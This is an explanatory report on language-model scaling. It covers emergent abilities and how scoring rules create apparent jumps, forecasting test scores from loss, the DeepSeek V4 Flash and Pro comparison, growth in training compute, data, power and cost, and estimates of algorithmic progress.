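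The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right. PaLM, which has the same basic design, beat chance with eight times GPT-3's training compute, so more scale was enough to overcome the problem.

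Some techniques worked only on large models. For example, having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer improved results on math word problems only if the model was trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

These thresholds are not fixed, as the table's entries for Gopher and Chinchilla show. A claim that an ability needs a certain number of parameters usually applies only to the training methods of a particular year. In the series that Wei and colleagues examined, models with around 10 billion parameters and 10²² training FLOP scored no better than guessing on MMLU. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash scored 88.7 percent before post-training. That model has only 13 billion active parameters, but it stores 284 billion, and its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 250 times as much as the earlier models used.

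### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the suddenness comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is

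p^L

As the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly too. But on a long task, p^L stays close to zero until p is high, then rises sharply. The table shows this for a task with 20 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily, while the success rate seems to start rising sharply somewhere above 0.90. The rise looks even more sudden on small tests. The weakest model in the table succeeds about once in 87 tries, so on a test with 50 such tasks it would more often than not solve none and look incapable.

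Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic depended on how its answers were scored. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict marking but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. However, they tested only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a sharp change in that range would have been hard to see.

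They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported cases in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. This would be stronger evidence if they had also reported what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those rules. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a series of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

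Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring explained the jumps in scores. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete.

For users, the jump is real whatever its cause, because a program that makes one mistake in every long calculation is nearly useless until it usually makes none. The scoring argument makes the jump easier to predict, since a developer who measures accuracy per step can calculate roughly when whole tasks will start to succeed.

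### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring, using copies of models saved during training. The researchers gave the models MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, and measured the probability given to the right option, accuracy, and the Brier score. The Brier score measures the error in a model's probabilities, so lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain point and then improved, so the tipping point remained even with measures that give partial credit.

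Chance in training also produces jumps in ability. Developers usually train only one model at each size, from a single random start. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many small models that were trained on addition from different random starts, then tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, some models managed the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The researchers described the curves of performance against model size using two scores from BIG-bench (also discussed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025), one that rises when a curve is smooth and one that rises when it contains a breakthrough. By picking different random starts, they could make progress on the same task look smooth or sudden.

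*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the result on Pythia, a public series of language models, and adds that when an ability appears during training is also random. Each jump coincided with the model learning a particular attention pattern, a rule for which earlier tokens to use. Larger models learned these patterns sooner on average. On this account, a larger model is more likely to acquire a given ability by the end of training, but no size guarantees it. The finding also supports the theory of Michaud's group that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt steps.

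By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during a single training run. There is still disagreement about how predictable the jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. Because a change in the prompt revealed the ability, a forecast based on model size alone would have missed it.

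### Predicting test scores from loss

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a large model's loss while training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

It also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve them. The formula was

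−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecasts were close for most of them, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted the forecast only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covered how fast an unreliable ability would become reliable, but it could not have predicted an ability that the small models lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

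In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39 percent) improved in a regular way as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or varied too much to tell.

The choice of data made a large difference. To compare models trained on different text, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to score better at a given loss, but the ranking reversed when they used computer code. Small changes in the test mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options.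 Some of the irregularity came from weak data. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters, so we can't assume the 39 percent figure applies to today's largest models.

Part of the difficulty in predicting what larger models can do comes from multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A model may double the probability of the right answer and still fail the question because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more, and the loss on the right answer does not measure that rise.

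More recent papers disagree on how serious the problem is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their size, design or tokens differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tests. It also notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities in dispute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes predicting scores from the loss on each token instead of the average loss, since one average cannot determine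 the results of every test.

A developer with a fixed collection of text can forecast a good deal about its larger models from its own small ones. Outsiders can't make such forecasts by comparing two companies' models, because the companies train on different text and rarely publish comparable losses.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro

Among released models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash come closest to a controlled comparison of model size. The company trained both on essentially the same text with largely the same settings. Pro has 5.6 times Flash's total parameters and nearly four times its active parameters and training compute.

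DeepSeek also tested each model with its reasoning switched off and at two levels of effort, "high" and "max". The table shows the results with reasoning off and at "max". All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which are ratings from head-to-head comparisons of professional work.

| Test | Flash, no reasoning | Flash, max | Pro, no reasoning | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (math competition) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
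| Apex (very hard math) | 1.0 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.2 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short facts) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 49.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | – | 1395 | – | 1554 |

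Extra thinking makes up for most of the difference in size on reasoning tasks. Flash, the smaller model, scored 94.8 percent on HMMT at maximum effort, while Pro scored 94.0 percent at high effort. At the same settings, Flash was also slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench and well ahead on Apex, by 33.0 to 27.4 percent. Flash can write nearly four times as many tokens as Pro with the same inference compute. With reasoning switched off, Flash also did better than Pro on HMMT.

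The two models nearly tie at maximum effort partly because some tests are easy. Both solve almost every problem on HMMT, which leaves little room for Pro to score higher. On Apex, where neither model solves half the problems, Pro leads by about five points.

On factual knowledge, however, Flash at maximum effort answered fewer SimpleQA questions than Pro did without reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to Flash's smaller size, as one would expect if facts take up space in the parameters. Flash already trailed Pro before post-training on FACTS Parametric, another test of recall, scoring 33.9 percent to Pro's 62.6.

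The results on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are mixed. Flash is within two points of Pro at fixing software on SWE-bench Verified, but it trails by 11 points on Terminal-Bench and by 10 on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web. Pro's 159-point rating lead on the professional tasks means that judges would prefer its work about 71 percent of the time. Missing knowledge may explain some of these gaps, but looking things up doesn't always help the smaller model catch up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Pro leads by 2.9 points without tools and 3.1 with them.

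The 20-step example suggests another reason why size might matter most on long tasks. If Pro makes slightly fewer mistakes per step, the difference would hardly show in a short answer but would add up over a long job. DeepSeek did not measure accuracy per step, so this is only a guess.

### GPT-4.5, Behemoth and Mythos Preview

Other large releases are more like medical case reports. Each describes one model, with no twin to compare it with.

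OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. The company had mainly scaled up pretraining, though it did not disclose the number of parameters or the compute. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI reported a score of 62.5 percent, up from 38.2 for GPT-4o. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 9.3 to 36.7 percent, but o3-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.3. These results fit the pattern of the two DeepSeek models, but they are weaker evidence because OpenAI had also changed its post-training, partly by using data derived from smaller models.

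Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. It had about 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones, more than twice as many active parameters as Kimi K3. If Meta trained it on all 30 trillion tokens it reported for the Llama 4 models, its training compute was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 69.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones.

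Four points is a small gain for 17 times the active parameters. But Maverick was trained partly to imitate Behemoth, so some of the smaller model's score was due to the larger one. Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. The trouble may have had more to do with Meta's training methods than with the model's size, but nobody outside the company can tell. If Meta had not announced Behemoth early, the public might never have heard of it. Other companies may have quietly abandoned large models, and if so, the models on the market make scaling look more reliable than it is.

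Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most impressive of the three and the least documented. Anthropic did not publish its size or training compute. According to leaked material, it belongs to a new class of models above the Opus line. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's supply of chips that training took around 10²⁷ FLOP. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. It also completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours, and early testers could leave it to work alone for many hours. Its scores were well above the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models.

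Greenblatt expected that larger or better pretraining explained much of the gain. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but kept the details confidential. Those advances could have made a larger model possible or improved a model of any size.

### Separating size from the other causes

Inference compute is the easiest cause to isolate, because a developer can run the same parameters at several levels of reasoning effort. Maximum effort raised Flash's scores by 54 points on HMMT and 11 on SimpleQA. These gains still depend on the model having been trained to use the extra time.

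In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training and found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so its exam results came mostly from pretraining. That finding doesn't apply to current models, whose developers use much more reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the best score that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score.

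DeepSeek's results from before and after post-training show how much a larger model's advantage depends on the ability tested. On SimpleQA-Verified, Pro led Flash by 25 points before post-training and by 24 points afterwards at maximum effort. In mathematics, it led by 7 points on one test before post-training and by less than half a point on HMMT afterwards. The tests and conditions differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but more training and thinking barely narrowed the gap in factual knowledge and nearly closed it on competition problems. Flash may also have had help from larger models during post-training, because DeepSeek trained each final model to imitate more than ten specialist models, and its system can handle specialists with trillions of parameters.

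DeepSeek would have had to train a third model, with Pro's total parameter count and Flash's active count, to separate the effect of total parameters from that of active parameters and training compute. The small controlled experiments on sparse models varied these quantities separately, but mainly measured loss rather than the abilities of finished products.

Comparisons between model generations also reflect improvements in data and method, which can easily outweigh size. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion total parameters and uses 8 billion to read each token and 16 billion to write one (DeepSeek, 2026). The company reported that it outperformed the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, and credited new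 pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. Four days after the launch, the company began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model is ready.

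## Growth in training compute and data, and its limits

Developers can increase a model's training compute without adding parameters, so the two have grown at different rates, with compute growing more steadily.

### How fast training compute has grown

Researchers estimate training compute in two ways. If a developer has published the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, researchers multiply the two numbers together and then by six (the 6ND rule). Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the training time and the fraction of top speed that the chips probably reached.

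In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gathered estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems. They plotted these on a logarithmic scale against publication date, fitted straight lines and found three trends.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
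| Late 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

The first trend roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010 with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The third trend starts with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and covers systems from large companies with unusually big budgets. Sevilla and colleagues picked these systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. They warned that the slower growth they found might be noise, because the group was so small.

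Later data support that warning. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the language models that use the most of it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute, or just over fourfold growth a year between the two models.

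The trend since early 2025 is less certain because companies have published little about their closed models in that time. If fivefold growth continued after Grok 4, a model setting the record for training compute in April 2026 would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders guess that Anthropic's Mythos models used 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These guesses are a little lower, but they are too rough to show a slowdown.

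The models trained with the most compute are not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased more than 50-fold over that period. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model because doing the same with a larger one would have required more time and experiments, and rivals were catching up.

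### More text, fewer active parameters

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 33 trillion in 2026. That is 110 times as many, or roughly 2.2-fold growth a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found a similar rate of 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models.

V4-Pro uses 28 percent as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but its training took about 31 times the compute because it was trained on far more text. Kimi K2 also used fewer parameters per token but more training compute than GPT-3, for the same reason.

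More text alone can't explain the compute used in the largest training runs. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would have to process about 1,700 trillion tokens to use as much training compute as Grok 4, and nobody has that much usable text. If compute grows fivefold a year and text 2.4-fold, compute per token of text has to double every year. That increase must come from more active parameters or from reinforcement learning, so the low active parameter counts of open models are a poor guide to those of the largest closed models.

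### Final runs, experiments and users

These growth rates cover only the final training run, the one that produces a released model. Companies also use compute to run experiments, generate training text, train models they never release, and answer users.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final runs by converting each model's training FLOP into chip-hours and assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They estimated that OpenAI's final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

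Serving users takes an amount of compute comparable to research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and users. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at about $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on serving users.

If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2025, they took about 5 percent of all its compute. A company in that position can enlarge its final runs faster than it acquires chips by giving up some experiments or some capacity for users. This works only for a while, because if final runs grow fivefold a year and total compute grows 2.5-fold, the runs' share doubles every year, from 5 to 40 percent in three years.

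### Chips and training time

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 drove up demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

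Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, that would take about three years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's.

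Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has also grown, 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would end up with a better model. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

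### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data center in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

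Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Running at 30 percent of top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. In 100 days it could complete a run nearly eight times as large, although its owner rents part of it to other companies.

The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but this growth looks likely to slow. At that pace, the largest site would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest one now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by then, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Developers can get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, and AI chips do about 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year.

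### The cost of a run and who pays for it

The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the actual fivefold growth, so most of that growth has come from higher spending. Grok 4's training cost about $500 million. If costs kept rising at the same rate, a run in mid-2030 would cost about $260 billion.

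So far, AI companies have kept finding the money for more compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At these rates, the two companies together spend about $90 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their revenue now roughly matches their spending on compute, though it may not cover their other costs.

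Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that by the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the data centers, were on track to invest more in total than their operations brought in. From then on, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep increasing their investment.

### The supply of human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much public text exists by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. They got about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough for training, but that training on it repeatedly is as useful as having three to five times as much text. With both adjustments, they put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

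They expected the largest training sets to reach that amount between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or somewhat earlier if developers overtrain their models. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens in 2026, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028, in line with this forecast. But published totals have recently grown much more slowly. Meta reported 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 in April 2025, including images and video. Closed developers may be using far more data.

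When fresh text runs short, developers can generate more or repeat what they have, which works almost as well as fresh text for about four passes. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes training a text generator on human documents and rewarding it for text that helps the main model at its current stage of learning. The paper concludes from earlier work that synthetic text has to stay close to human sources to be useful. If so, generated text can extend the supply of human text but not replace it, and no public experiment shows by how much at tens of trillions of tokens.

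Developers can spend more compute on reinforcement learning without more human text, because it relies on problems whose answers a program can check. Until late 2024, they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. By one estimate, they could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace the two would be equal after eight months, and post-training compute could then grow only as fast as the whole budget. MiniMax, at least, did not reach that point with M4, whose reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. Good problems also take time to design, and DeepSeek's results suggest that reinforcement learning improves mathematical ability much more than factual knowledge.

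A shortage of text could make models larger. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal forum analysis, Nesov expects the largest training run of 2031 to have only a fifteenth of the ideal amount of text. Nesov assumes developers would compensate by both repeating the text about four times and building a model about four times as large as they otherwise would.

### Whether growth can last until 2030

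Epoch AI's researchers have made the best-known case that growth will continue, as well as much of the case for expecting a slowdown. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable delays that limit how fast a training run can go). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also projects that the trends will continue. It lists the most likely reasons they might not, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

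The supply of text is the weakest part of this case. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal model trained on the entire usable stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 figure. The remaining compute would have to go to overtraining on repeated or synthetic text, to training on other kinds of data or to reinforcement learning.

Investment is the strongest part of the case for continued growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) set out a conservative scenario in which the cost of hardware for the largest training run levels off at $30 billion by 2030. The New Carlisle data center has already cost about $35 billion, though that figure covers the whole site, not just the hardware. In the median scenario, the hardware cost reaches $200 billion and training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year.

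The main argument for a slowdown is that investment can't keep growing fast enough to sustain the current growth in compute. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute every year only if total investment more than doubles annually. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

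Larger projects also take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The delay has not shown up in spending yet. The article started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI's budget has since tripled in a year.

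Nesov's projection, which combines several of these limits, has the largest training run growing from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or nearly fourfold a year, and then to 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year. The inputs are guesses, but the timing of the slowdown is plausible, because developers can still shift compute into final runs and take a larger share of the world's chips for two or three years. Compute would keep growing after that even if spending on chips stopped rising, because companies would add new chips to those they already had, and each generation would do more work per dollar.

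## How much better methods have contributed

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute, so models improve faster than growth in compute alone would explain. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training text.

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a developer who adopts it can match one who uses the old method with twice the compute. Effective compute, the quantity in Aschenbrenner's forecast, is the actual training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

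### Separating methods from compute

To measure the gain, researchers need each model's training compute, performance and release date. Some pick a level of performance and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example of how misleading this method can be when few models are comparable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

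Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted one formula to many models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers. For about 231 of these, they had the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard text collections.

Their formula is a version of Hoffmann's, without the constant E, which their data were too noisy to pin down:

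L = A/N′^α + B/D′^β

N′ = N × e^(g × t) and D′ = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model counts as if it had more parameters and training tokens than it really had, and the fit determines how much more. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The conference version of the paper gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or a yearly factor of between 1.5 and 64.

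If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for nearly 60 percent of the growth in effective compute. Ho's group also estimated how much each factor lowered the prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the changes could have happened. By this measure, larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. For the improvement from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, the shares were 57 percent for more parameters, 36 percent for more text and 7 percent for better methods.

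These shares are uncertain because models grew at the same time as methods improved. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. No pair of models in the data showed a 22,000-fold gain.

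### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They undid well-known improvements one at a time in small models. Most improvements had cut the necessary compute by less than half. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate effects would have suggested 21.7-fold. Improvements overlap, so combining the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates progress.

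One of those changes, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, mattered far more in larger models. The LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another, was the standard language model before 2017. The Transformer relies on attention. When Gundlach's group trained both at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

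They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total is 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. Part of what Ho's group measured as a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from developers applying two old ideas at larger scale.

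The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over dense Transformers. If training compute grows more slowly after 2028, as the limits on chips and investment suggest, the part of algorithmic progress that depends on increasing scale would slow too.

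Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the result is extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data.

### Better data and the estimates of 2026

Better data may account for most of the progress that more compute doesn't explain. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all of that remainder "algorithmic progress", since developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about.

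In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and data together gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

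Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it kept the training of large models from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in small experiments. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones. Large models have room for lower-quality text, and they need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat what remained dozens of times.

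*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses results from a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Entrants all train on the same text, so the contest isolates the effect of better methods. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data and better use of it.

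Comparisons of released models give much higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and uses it to estimate efficiency. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

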